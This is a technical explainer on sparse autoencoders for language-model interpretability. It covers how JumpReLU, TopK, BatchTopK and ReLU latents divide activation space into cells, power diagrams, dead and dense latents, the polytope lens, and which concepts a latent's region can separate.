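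To estimate this gradient from a batch, the researchers used a straight-through estimator, which replaces the step's true derivative with an artificial one that is nonzero only for scores within a narrow window around the threshold. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. They used a width of 0.001 after rescaling the activation vectors to a standard size.

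The L0 penalty gives a gradient only to the thresholds, so the encoder rows, biases and decoder directions train only for reconstruction. An L1 penalty would also give a direct gradient to the encoder row and bias of every active latent.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents each on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At a given L0, the language model predicted consistently better with JumpReLU reconstructions than with Gated ones, and as well as or slightly better than with TopK ones. The comparison covers only this model, though they mention very similar preliminary results on the Pythia models.

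Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, note that JumpReLU and TopK reconstructions jump when x crosses a boundary, while ReLU reconstructions change continuously. Two almost identical vectors on opposite sides of a JumpReLU boundary have reconstructions that differ by about θ times the decoder direction. The language model's own layers have no such jumps. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues considered whether these jumps would cause overfitting and found no evidence of it on held-out data, but they did not test whether the latents capture variables the model uses in its computation.

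### TopK and regions that are not convex

A TopK SAE turns on the k latents with the highest scores for each token, except any with a score of zero or less. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) took this rule from older work on autoencoders and applied it to language models. TopK needs no sparsity penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes.

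A latent's cut-off now depends on the other latents' scores for the same token. Zhang and colleagues call this relative activation, in contrast to the absolute activation of a ReLU latent. Each latent's region lies inside its positive half-space but may not fill it.

In this example, k = 2 and the three latents on the earlier plane have scores x₁ − 1, x₂ − 1 and x₁ + x₂ − 3.

| Vector | Score of latent 1 | Score of latent 2 | Score of latent 3 | Latents on |
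|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.9) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| (3.05, 3.4), the midpoint | 2.05 | 2.4 | 3.45 | 2 and 3 |
| (5, 4.9) | 4 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 1 and 3 |

Latent 1 is on at both ends of the line segment but off at its midpoint, so its region is not convex. A convex region would contain the whole segment. At the midpoint, latent 1's score is about 20 times higher than at (1.1, 1.9), but the other two scores are higher still.

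We can find the whole region by working out which latent ranks last at each point. Latent 3 ranks last where x₁ and x₂ are both below 2. Latent 2 ranks last where x₁ is above 2 and x₂ is below x₁. Latent 1 ranks last where x₂ is above 2 and x₁ is below x₂. These three wedges meet at (2, 2), with angles of 90, 135 and 135 degrees respectively. Latent 1 is in the top two wherever latent 2 or latent 3 ranks last. Those two wedges together span 225 degrees, so their union is not convex. Latent 1's region is the part of this union where x₁ is above 1, because its score must also be positive.

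In a trained SAE, a TopK latent can be off even when its score is high. Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of a Gemma model and looked at tokens where a broad latent was off but a narrower, related latent was on. With k = 20, the broad latent's score was positive on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. With k at 80 or more, the broad latent generally fell well short of the top k, with a median rank between 500 and 2,900.

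### Encoders as projections

Hindupur and colleagues describe the different activation functions in one framework. They treat a token's scores as a vector with one coordinate per latent, and restrict the SAE's code to a certain set of vectors. The activation function projects the scores onto this set, which means it picks the vector in the set closest to the scores.

For a ReLU SAE, the set contains every vector with no negative coordinates, so the projection changes negative scores to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For a TopK SAE, the vectors must also have at most k nonzero coordinates. At the point (2.5, 1.2), the three latents in our example have scores of (1.5, 0.2, 0.7). With k = 2, changing the 0.2 to zero moves this vector by only 0.2, compared with 0.7 for the third score. The closest allowed vector is therefore (1.5, 0, 0.7), which keeps the two largest scores.

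JumpReLU is not a single projection in this account. Hindupur and colleagues write it as the sum of two parts:

JumpReLU(z) = ReLU(z − θ) + θ × step(z − θ)

The step function is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Applying it to each coordinate of a vector is equivalent to adding ½ to every coordinate and then projecting onto the nearest corner of the hypercube whose corners are the vectors with all coordinates 0 or 1.

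The framework also helps explain the jumps. Projection onto a closed convex set is always continuous, so ReLU, whose set is closed and convex, has no jumps. The TopK set and the corners of a hypercube are not convex. When two latents tie for last place in the top k, two allowed vectors are equally close to the scores, and a tiny change in x can switch the projection from one to the other.

A latent's region is the set of vectors x in activation space that turn it on. The projection acts on scores, so we have to work back through the encoder to find this region. Hindupur and colleagues find that the regions are half-spaces for ReLU and JumpReLU. For TopK, they start with the vectors that turn on a particular group of k latents. These vectors form a hyperpyramid, an unbounded region with flat sides and a single corner. A latent's full region is the union of the hyperpyramids for all the groups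 that contain it.

One paper concludes that TopK latents suit concepts that differ in angle, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate.

### When the pyramids are true cones

Hindupur and colleagues define the TopK encoder without a separate bias for each latent, and note that a centring vector c moves the corner of the pyramids from the origin to c. The scores are then wᵢ · (x − c). Multiplying x − c by any positive number multiplies every score by the same number, so the order and signs of the scores stay the same. Each pyramid is therefore a cone with its corner at c, and whether a latent is on depends only on the direction of x − c.

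Zhang and colleagues include encoder biases in their definition of TopK, which generally breaks this rule. The boundary where latents i and j swap ranks is

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · x + (bᵢ − bⱼ) = 0

The ranking boundaries all share a corner only if there is a point p where every latent has the same score. In the three-latent example, every score is 1 at (2, 2), so the ranking boundaries meet there. The boundaries of the positive half-spaces also pass through p only if the common score is zero. Because it is 1 in the example, they miss p, and latent 1's wedges are cut off at x₁ = 1.

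Three latents in a plane are a special case. For a dictionary of 65,000 latents in 4,096 dimensions, the condition gives 65,000 equations but only 4,097 unknowns, which are the coordinates of p and the common score. No solution exists unless the biases have a particular pattern. For example, if all the encoder biases are equal, the ranking boundaries all pass through c. The positive-score boundaries also pass through c only if the shared bias is zero.

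With general biases, the vectors that turn on a particular group of latents still form a convex region with flat sides, which Budd and colleagues identify as a cell of a power diagram. But the region can have many corners or even be bounded, and whether a latent is on can depend on the length of x − c as well as its direction. The biases matter less far from c, where differences in wᵢ · (x − c) dominate. The claim that TopK separates concepts by angle is therefore exact without encoder biases but approximate with them, and the approximation gets worse as the differences between the biases grow relative to typical differences between the scores.

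### BatchTopK

A TopK SAE with k = 50 uses up to 50 latents for every token, whether the token is simple or complex. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead. The SAE keeps the B × k largest scores in a batch of B tokens, so some tokens can have more than k active latents and others fewer.

If the three vectors from the TopK example form a batch and k = 2, BatchTopK keeps the six largest of the nine scores. All six belong to (3.05, 3.4) and (5, 4.9), so these two vectors have three active latents each and (1.1, 1.9) has none. The sixth-largest score is 2.05 and the seventh is 0.9, so a threshold of 1.5 would keep the same six. With this threshold, latent 1 is active in the half-space x₁ > 2.5.

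*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the same difference in terms of optimisation. It treats the sparsity limit as a constraint on the reconstruction problem, with a multiplier that sets the penalty for using latents. Each token has its own multiplier in TopK, whereas all tokens in a batch share one in BatchTopK.

After training, a BatchTopK SAE uses JumpReLU with a single global threshold, so that a token's activations do not depend on the other tokens in the batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Each latent's region is therefore a half-space, unlike the regions of TopK latents, which can be non-convex.

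Using one threshold for the whole dictionary does not restrict the choice of half-spaces, because each latent still has its own encoder row and bias. But all latents must share the same minimum nonzero activation, θ, while a JumpReLU SAE can learn a different minimum for each latent. This restriction does not seem to do much harm. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B consistently better than TopK and about as well as JumpReLU. They did not test directly whether BatchTopK's latents were as easy to interpret.

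### Dead latents

If all the training vectors lie on the off side of a latent's boundary, the latent never turns on and is called dead. In practice researchers use a cut-off. Gao and colleagues, for example, count a latent as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens.

A dead latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. With r = x − x̂ for the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the gradients of the squared error for an active ReLU latent are

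for the encoder row: −2 (dᵢ · r) x

for the bias: −2 (dᵢ · r)

for the decoder direction: −2 aᵢ r

If the latent is off, a small change to its row or bias leaves its activation at zero, so the gradients for both are zero. The decoder gradient is also zero because aᵢ is zero. All these gradients are zero even if the latent's decoder direction is exactly what the reconstruction lacks. The L1 penalty's gradient is also zero for inactive latents. A change in the shared centre c could still bring some data over the boundary, but the inactive latent contributes no gradient toward that change.

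The L1 penalty can also cause latents to die. On every token where a latent is active, the penalty lowers its bias. If the latent improves reconstruction too little to offset this, its boundary moves outwards until no data lies beyond it. The latent then gets no gradient to bring it back.

JumpReLU thresholds train only on scores inside the narrow window around them, so a latent whose scores never come near its threshold is stuck in the same way. A TopK latent can die if its score is never among the k largest, even when many inputs lie in its positive half-space. It may become active again if the scores of other latents fall.

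Bricken and colleagues reset the encoder rows of dead latents to revive them. Gao and colleagues instead added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, that uses the highest-scoring dead latents to reconstruct the part of the vector that the active latents missed. This gives the dead latents a gradient, and almost none remained dead by the end of training. AuxK may work less well when k is very small. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), SAEs with a lower k took much longer to recover their dead latents, especially in wide dictionaries, and some had not recovered all of them when training ended.

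### Dense latents

A dense latent has nearly all the data on the active side of its boundary. If a ReLU latent is active for every vector in the data, its activation is always w · x + b, and its boundary does not divide the data. Listing the passages that activate it then doesn't help identify its meaning, although the strength of its activation may still be informative.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues found more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated ones. These latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 of about 131,000. But 80 latents that are each active on at least 10% of tokens would add at least 8 to the L0 (the average number of active latents per token), which was below 100 in all these SAEs. So these latents can still be a noticeable share of those active on a typical token.

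The penalties may explain some of the difference. With an L1 penalty, a latent that has large activations on most tokens adds a lot to the loss, whereas an L0 penalty adds the same λ for each nonzero activation, whatever its size. TopK has no penalty, so a latent that greatly reduces the error on most tokens can be among the k active latents each time. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues found that these very frequent latents tended to be harder to interpret. They thought changing the JumpReLU loss could reduce the number of these latents, but might make JumpReLU's reconstructions no better than those of Gated SAEs.

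### Which types are in use in 2026

Recent large dictionaries mostly use TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU. Qwen-Scope uses TopK, Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs.

The main practical advantage of TopK and BatchTopK is that researchers can choose the number of active latents directly. With an L1 penalty, they have to train SAEs with several values of λ to find one that gives the L0 they want. *BehaviorBox* (2025) gives direct control of the average L0 as its reason for using BatchTopK, and *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) notes that there is no L1 coefficient to tune. After training, TopK still limits the number of active latents for each token, but BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold, so its average L0 can change on text unlike its training data.

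JumpReLU needs no sorting of scores, which makes it cheaper to train than TopK. Its L0 is harder to control, but Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues also describe a penalty that steers training towards a chosen value:

λ (L0 / target − 1)²

Training does not always reach this target. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), JumpReLU SAEs trained with added noise had a target of 256 active latents but reached only 203 and 122 at the two highest noise levels. The noise pushed scores below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs kept their set sparsity under noise.

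Gated SAEs are less useful now that JumpReLU gives the same half-spaces with one score per latent and no auxiliary loss. ReLU SAEs remain useful as a baseline and for theory. Zhang and colleagues trained ReLU and TopK SAEs in 2026 but proved their geometric results for ReLU because its regions are half-spaces, and any intersection of half-spaces is convex.

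## How all the hyperplanes together divide activation space

For any vector, some latents in a dictionary are on and the rest are off. The set of latents that are on is the vector's activation pattern, and all the vectors that share a pattern form a cell.

### Patterns and cells

In a ReLU SAE, a pattern specifies one side of every latent's hyperplane, so its cell is the intersection of those half-spaces. Mathematicians call a finite set of hyperplanes an arrangement, and *Exact signal recovery from generative priors with sigmoid output activation* (2026) describes the cells of an arrangement in the same way. The description also fits Gated, JumpReLU and trained BatchTopK SAEs because they too have one hyperplane per latent.

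The three latents from the earlier example are on when x₁ > 1, when x₂ > 1 and when x₁ + x₂ > 3. They divide the plane as follows:

| Latents on | Cell |
|---|---|
| none | x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 |
| 1 | x₁ > 1, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 |
| 2 | x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ > 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 |
| 1 and 2 | x₁ > 1, x₂ > 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 |
| 1 and 3 | x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ > 3 |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ > 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | x₁ > 1, x₂ > 1 and x₁ + x₂ > 3 |

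Three latents have eight possible on/off patterns, but only seven of them correspond to cells. Latent 3 is never on by itself, because two coordinates of at most 1 cannot add up to more than 3. The cell where only latents 1 and 2 are on is a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the other six cells extend to infinity. Latent 1's half-space is the union of the four cells in which it is on.

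Every cell is convex, meaning that if two vectors share a pattern, so does every vector on the straight line between them. Each latent's score changes at a constant rate along that line, so a score that is positive at both ends stays positive throughout, and a score that is zero or negative at both ends never becomes positive.

TopK cells are also convex. The points where one latent has a higher pre-activation than another form a half-space, and a TopK cell is the intersection of these half-spaces over every pair of an active and an inactive latent. Budd and colleagues count K(d − K) such half-spaces for d latents with K active. For the Qwen-Scope dictionaries with 65,536 latents and K = 50, that is about 3.3 million half-spaces per cell, though many may be redundant.

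### One affine map per cell

Within a cell the set S of active latents is fixed, so the reconstruction is

x̂ = c + Σ (wᵢ · x + bᵢ) dᵢ, summed over the latents i in S

This is an affine map, meaning a matrix times x plus a constant. The matrix is the sum of dᵢwᵢᵀ over the active latents. Each term has rank one, so the rank of the matrix is at most the number of active latents. Budd and colleagues say the rank equals that number, but this is true only if the active encoder rows are linearly independent and the active decoder directions are also linearly independent. When all three latents in our example are on, the rank is at most two because the plane has two dimensions.

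Suppose the centre c is (1, 1) and latents 1 and 2 have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the cell where no latent is on, the SAE reconstructs every vector as (1, 1). Where only latent 1 is on, it reconstructs (x₁, x₂) as (x₁, 1), which flattens the cell onto a line. Where both latents are on, it reconstructs every vector exactly.

In a stream with 4,096 dimensions and 50 active latents, the vector can move in at least 4,046 independent directions without changing its latent activations or its reconstruction, as long as it stays in the same cell.

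Reconstructions jump at JumpReLU and TopK boundaries but not at ReLU ones. When x crosses a ReLU latent's hyperplane, the matrix of the reconstruction map gains or loses the term dᵢwᵢᵀ, but the latent's activation is zero on the hyperplane, so the maps on the two sides agree there.

In a TopK SAE, the size of the jump depends on where x crosses the boundary. If latents i and j tie at a score s for the last place in the top K, the reconstruction jumps by s(dⱼ − dᵢ). In our example with K = 2, latent 3 scores highest at (3, 3), and latents 1 and 2 tie for second place with a score of 2. A tiny step across the diagonal replaces two units of (1, 0) with two units of (0, 1) and moves the reconstruction by about 2.8. At (10, 10) they tie at 9, and the jump is about 12.7. A TopK jump can therefore be much larger than a JumpReLU jump, whose size is the same everywhere on the boundary.

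The encoder alone determines the cells, and the decoder then determines the map in each cell. Budd and colleagues use this to train SAEs in alternating steps. They fix the encoder and solve exactly for the best decoder, which is an ordinary least-squares problem, then fix the decoder and adjust the encoder by gradient descent. On up to 10,000 activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, their method gave ReLU SAEs a lower test loss than standard training, especially when data was scarce, and made the codes about 15% sparser. For TopK SAEs, the method was unstable unless K was large, and it did worse than standard training even at K = 320 and K = 640. SAEs normally train on billions of vectors, so the experiment is weak evidence about full-size dictionaries.

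### How many cells there are

Let r(d, n) be the largest number of cells that d hyperplanes can make in n dimensions. The first d hyperplanes cut a new one into at most r(d, n − 1) pieces, since the new hyperplane is itself a space of n − 1 dimensions. Each piece divides one old cell in two, so

r(d + 1, n) = r(d, n) + r(d, n − 1)

Two lines that cross make four cells in the plane. A third line crosses them at two points, which divide it into three pieces, so it adds three cells and brings the total to seven. The general solution, as *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (2026) states it, is

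r(d, n) = C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, n)

where C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j hyperplanes from d. The number of cells reaches this bound when the hyperplanes are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as parallel hyperplanes or three lines through one point. For d = 3 and n = 2, the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

If there are no more latents than dimensions, the sum is 2ᵈ and every pattern can have a cell. But SAEs usually have many more latents than dimensions. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and for a dictionary of 16,384 latents the bound is about 2^9,592. There are 2^16,384 conceivable patterns, so almost all of them are geometrically impossible. Budd and colleagues give the number of regions as 2ᵈ for ReLU and JumpReLU and C(d, K) for TopK, but these are counts of patterns, many of which may have no cell.

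Almost all of the cells that exist contain no data. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens gives about 2^43 activation vectors at a layer, and each lies in one cell, so they occupy at most that many cells. Sparsity reduces the number of relevant patterns, but there are still about 2^486 ways to choose 50 active latents from 16,384.

Nobody could label these cells one by one, and two tokens with similar meanings will rarely have the same pattern. Researchers therefore compare patterns by how much they overlap. A common measure is the Hamming distance, the number of latents that are on in one pattern and off in the other. For an SAE with one hyperplane per latent, this equals the number of hyperplanes that separate the two activation vectors.

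### TopK cells as a power diagram

A Voronoi diagram divides space among a set of points, called centroids, by assigning each x to the nearest one. A power diagram also gives each centroid μᵢ a weight αᵢ, and assigns x to the centroid with the smallest value of

‖x − μᵢ‖² − αᵢ

Budd and colleagues prove that the cells of a TopK SAE form a power diagram. Their version of TopK keeps the K largest scores even if some are negative. In a power diagram, giving a centroid a larger weight enlarges its cell, but the boundaries remain flat.

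For K = 1, take the encoder rows as centroids and choose the weights to match the biases:

μᵢ = wᵢ

αᵢ = 2bᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖²

Expanding the square gives

‖x − μᵢ‖² − αᵢ = ‖x‖² − 2(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, so the latent with the highest score has the smallest weighted distance, and the K highest-scoring latents have the K smallest. Grouping points by which K centroids have the smallest weighted distances divides the space into what Budd and colleagues call a Kth-order power diagram.

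This is also an ordinary power diagram with one centroid per group of K latents. The K highest-scoring latents are the group with the highest average score, and a group's average score is itself a linear score. Its row is the average of the group's encoder rows, and its bias is the average of their biases. Applying the K = 1 result to these averages gives group S the centroid and weight

ν_S = average of wᵢ over S

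β_S = ‖ν_S‖² + 2 × (average of bᵢ over S)

In our example with K = 2, latents 1 and 2 have the centroid (½, ½) and the weight −1.5. Latents 1 and 3 have (1, ½) and −2.75, and latents 2 and 3 have (½, 1) and −2.75. At the point (2, 2), all three weighted distances are 6, so the cells meet there, as we found earlier by comparing scores. The centroid (1, ½) lies outside its own cell because latent 3 has the lowest score there, so a centroid isn't necessarily a typical vector for its group.

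Not every power diagram can come from a TopK SAE. With four latents and K = 2, the six centroids are the midpoints between four encoder rows, so they always form three pairs with the same sum. Six points chosen at random generally don't. (Budd and colleagues offer the corners of a regular hexagon as an impossible case, but they are in fact the midpoints between (0, 0), (−2, 0), (1, √3) and (1, −√3).)

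Zhang et al. and Hindupur et al. define TopK so that a latent with a negative score stays off, which is equivalent to adding a final ReLU. The ReLU makes no difference for a vector with at least K positive scores. A vector with fewer has the same active latents as in a ReLU SAE. With this ReLU, the three latents make six cells instead of three: one with no active latents, one for latent 1, one for latent 2 and one for each pair. Each cell is still an intersection of half-spaces, but the six together no longer form the theorem's power diagram.

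### Between k-means and local PCA

The k-means algorithm sorts data into k clusters and represents each vector by the average of its cluster. Budd and colleagues treat it as a simple autoencoder whose code records only the cluster and whose decoder returns that cluster's average. An SAE extends this scheme by letting the reconstruction vary within a cell and by forming cells from combinations of active latents, so it can have far more cells than latents.

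They also work out the most accurate autoencoder that is affine on each region of a given partition. In each region, it starts from the average of the data and adds the directions in which the data there varies most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). If each direction used adds a penalty of λ per vector, the best choice is to keep those along which the variance exceeds λ, so the number of directions can differ from region to region.

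An SAE can't match this accuracy in general, because its cells must share the same d decoder directions. But local PCA fits separate directions in each region, so the third entry of its code in one region is unrelated to the third entry in another, and every region would need its own labels. An SAE latent contributes the same decoder direction in every cell where it is on, so we can give it a single label. Budd and colleagues describe this as sacrificing some accuracy for interpretability. The latent's meaning may still differ between cells, even though its direction is the same.

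In a small illustration with 100 points in a plane, TopK SAEs had a lower error than k-means with three clusters and a higher error than k-means with one PCA direction per cluster. The first result is unsurprising, since the SAEs had 80 latents and k-means had only three cluster averages.

### The polytope lens

A language model's own nonlinearities also divide activation space, with or without an SAE. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed the resulting cells as the units for describing what a network has learned. In a ReLU network, each neuron in the first layer has a hyperplane, and the layer computes a single affine map in each cell. Neurons in later layers divide the cells further, and their boundaries bend where they meet earlier ones. Each cell is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and has what Black and colleagues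 call a spline code, a binary code that shows which neurons are on.

They objected to describing networks only by directions for two reasons. A list of directions leaves out the nonlinearities that suppress interference in superposition, and multiplying an activation vector by a constant can change its meaning. When they scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar in the image classifier InceptionV1, the network classified it as a cheetah. The vector still pointed the same way, but the scaling had switched some neurons in later layers on or off. A direction's meaning therefore holds only over some range of lengths, which the hypothesis that features are directions doesn't specify.

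Black and colleagues derived three predictions from their view and tested them.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" predicted that a direction with several meanings passes through several groups of polytopes with one meaning each. The paper tested this by clustering activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small and examining the inputs in each cluster. Most clusters had a single recognisable theme, such as a type of animal or DNA strings. Clustering by spline codes alone also gave coherent groups. But most directions extracted from the same activations by non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard way to find additive parts, also had a single meaning. The results therefore support the prediction but don't show that polytopes describe the network better than directions do.

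A second prediction was that polytope boundaries are denser between inputs with different meanings. The density for a pair of images was the Hamming distance between their spline codes divided by the ordinary distance between their activation vectors. In trained InceptionV1, this density was higher for images from different classes than for images from the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew towards the output. It did not appear in an untrained network.

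They also expected dense boundaries to mark where a direction stops having its usual meaning as the vector's length changes. Boundaries seem to mark a lower limit on the length, but not an upper one. As they shrank a vector, the boundary density peaked about halfway to the origin. As they lengthened it, the predicted class often changed in places with few boundaries.

Black and colleagues were unsure whether the approach's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It replaces directions valid everywhere with directions valid only locally, and they had no method for turning polytopes into separate features that people could understand individually.

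### The model's cells and the SAE's cells

When a vector crosses one of the model's boundaries, a neuron switches on or off, which changes the model's next computation. Crossing an SAE's boundary changes only our description of the vector, unless researchers feed the SAE's reconstruction back into the model. Training a second SAE on the same layer produces different SAE cells but leaves the model's cells unchanged. Evidence about one kind of cell doesn't carry over to the other, so Black and colleagues' results don't show that SAE boundaries separate meanings.

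The model's polytopes are exact only for piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU. Many transformers, including GPT-2, use smooth functions, for which Black and colleagues suggest "soft" polytopes. The number of polytopes is also very large. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recorded patterns for 220,738 inputs in a small transformer with ReLU MLPs and found 67,313 distinct patterns in the first MLP and 145,834 in the second, or about three inputs per pattern in the first and 1.5 in the second.

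A classifier that picks the class with the highest linear score follows the TopK rule with K = 1, so its classes also form a power diagram in the space of the last layer. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to interpret a network's own linear regions by labelling each with the class it leads to, but SAE cells have no such built-in label.

### How patterns change between related prompts

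If each latent stood for an independent feature, adding a feature to the input would turn on more latents and leave the others on. For example, "yellow shovel" would turn on the latents for "shovel" plus some for yellow. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this by putting up to five adjectives before each of 200 nouns in the sentence "This is a …" and comparing which latents were on at the noun.

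Across several model families, adding adjectives to a noun typically turned off 20% to 60% of the latents that were on for the bare noun. With one adjective, this share rose through the layers to about 50%. More adjectives raised it further, though the first usually had the largest effect.

When Bolik and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on artificial vectors with known features, sufficiently wide dictionaries mostly combined the patterns for two features as predicted. However, the feature directions were nearly orthogonal, so the features interfered with each other very little. TopK SAEs can't always combine patterns this way, because once K latents are on, a new one can turn on only if another turns off.

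When a latent turns off, the activation may still be close to that latent's boundary. To check this, Bolik and colleagues examined the scores of lost latents, focusing on those that the same SAE had detected at earlier layers. They called scores between −θ and θ near-zero and scores below −θ negative, where θ is the latent's JumpReLU threshold, or 0.1 for SAEs without one. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of these lost latents had near-zero scores at the noun, and Llama 3.1 8B was broadly similar. In Mistral-7B, almost all were negative. In GPT-2 Small, neither group was large.

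A JumpReLU latent turns on at θ, though, so a score near zero is still about θ short of the boundary, and a score of −θ is 2θ short. The Gemma result shows that most of these latents had weak scores rather than strongly negative ones, but it doesn't show that a small change in the activation would have turned them back on. The fixed value of 0.1 makes comparisons between models even harder. Bolik and colleagues based it on an argument about angles, but a score also depends on the lengths of the activation vector and the encoder row. GPT-2's SAEs use TopK, so some of its lost latents may have dropped out of the top K while keeping a clearly positive score.

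Interference between latents might explain some of the losses. Bolik and colleagues added random mixtures of decoder directions to the noun's vector, scaled to that vector's length. In some layers of the Gemma models, mixtures with positive coefficients turned off a similar share of latents, but the losses did not increase with depth as they had with real adjectives. Another possible cause is absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption lost latents at similar rates. The model itself might also represent a yellow shovel differently from a shovel, in which case the losses would reflect a real change in the model's activations.

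Patterns still carry useful information. Bolik and colleagues grouped 30,000 text snippets by shared active latents and found coherent groups, such as one about political conferences. But patterns were not clearly better than the original vectors at recovering human categories such as "bird". On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best layer of Gemma 3 270M scored 0.47 with the original vectors and between 0.38 and 0.46 with patterns, depending on the SAE. For the three larger Gemma 3 models, the best SAE scored slightly higher than the original vectors. Neither the patterns nor the original vectors reliably reproduced people's judgements of which birds are most typical.

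### Exemplar partitioning

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divides activation space without an SAE or any training by gradient descent. Its method processes activation vectors one at a time. If a vector is within a set distance of an existing exemplar, it joins the region of the nearest one. Otherwise, it becomes a new exemplar. The exemplars define a Voronoi diagram, and a smaller set distance gives more and finer regions. One run on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B produced 5,129 regions. Researchers can interpret a region by reading the passages whose vectors fall in it.

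This method doesn't assume that a vector is a sum of a few feature directions. Each exemplar is a vector the model produced, unlike the centroids of a TopK SAE. The order of the data affects which vectors become exemplars, since an early vector can take the place of a later one.

Like k-means, exemplar partitioning puts each vector in exactly one region. If 20 features could each be present or absent independently, exemplar partitioning would need about a million regions to separate all the combinations, while an SAE could in principle use 20 latents. Exemplar partitioning is better suited to activations that form distinct clusters than to those in which many features combine freely.

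## Which concepts these regions can and cannot capture

A concept such as "Chinese text" corresponds to the set of all activation vectors that the model produces on Chinese text. A latent also corresponds to a set of vectors, its activation region. Zhang and colleagues therefore judge whether a latent has learned a concept by comparing the two sets. A latent detects a concept if it is on for practically all of the concept's vectors, even if other vectors also turn it on. It separates the concept if it is also off for every other vector in the data. It approximates the concept if its region also fits the concept closely in parts of the space with no data.

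Detection alone is a weak requirement, since a latent that is always active detects every concept. Experiments in this area mostly use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's active points that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's points where the latent is active). An F1 of 1 means that the latent is active on all of the concept's points and no others.

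### Convex hulls and a surrounded concept

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single ReLU latent can separate a concept exactly when the concept's hull does not touch the hull of all the other points. A boundary that separates the concept from the other points also separates their hulls. Conversely, if the hulls do not touch, a boundary halfway between their two closest points, at right angles to the line joining them, separates the hulls.

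Suppose five concepts are discs of radius 1 in a plane, with equally many data points in each. One disc is centred on the origin, and the others are centred at (4, 0), (0, 4), (−4, 0) and (0, −4). The middle disc lies inside the convex hull of the other four, so no single latent can separate it from them. The best half-planes, such as x₁ + x₂ < 2, cover the middle disc and two of its neighbours, giving a recall of 1, a precision of ⅓ and an F1 of 0.5.

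A second latent, which is on where x₁ + x₂ > −2, also has an F1 of 0.5, but it covers the other two neighbours. Both latents are on together only in the strip between their boundaries, and the middle disc is the only one in that strip. The pair therefore identifies the middle concept perfectly, although each latent looks polysemantic on its own because it is on for three of the five concepts.

The condition for several latents is weaker than the condition for one, because different latents can exclude different points. A finite group of ReLU latents, all on at once, can separate a concept exactly when the concept's convex hull contains none of the other points and no point where those points accumulate. The hull matters because the region where the whole group is on is convex, so if it covers the concept, it also covers the hull.

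| Concept | One ReLU latent | Several, all on |
|---|---|---|
| the right-hand disc | yes | yes |
| the middle disc | no | yes, with two |
| the left and right discs together | no | no |

A set of latents that must all be on cannot capture the last concept, because the concept's convex hull contains the middle disc. If either of two latents were enough, one could pick out the left disc and the other the right disc. A single TopK latent might also capture the concept, since the latent's region need not be convex.

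These theorems describe what a ReLU encoder could represent with enough latents and freely chosen rows and biases, not what it learns in training. They also rule out very little when a concept is tested on a small sample. A hyperplane in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma-2-2B can split any 2,305 points in general position into any two groups, so a concept tested on a few hundred examples will nearly always look linearly separable.

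Approximation is harder than separation because the region has to match the concept's shape. For a convex concept with a smooth, curved boundary in r dimensions, Zhang and colleagues show that the error of the best group of m latents is at most proportional to m^(−2/(r−1)). In two dimensions, doubling the number of latents cuts this bound to a quarter. In 16 dimensions, halving the bound takes about 180 times as many latents. The actual error may be smaller than the bound, but in their synthetic tests it also fell more slowly in higher dimensions.

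### Groups of latents in trained SAEs

To find out what training does, Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on clusters of points in a plane. They ranked the latents by F1 for each cluster, then scored the region where the top N were all active. For a surrounded cluster, the F1 of a ReLU SAE rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven. For a TopK SAE, it rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three. These figures are from the best of ten training runs, which is reasonable for a test of what is possible, but scores varied a good deal between runs.

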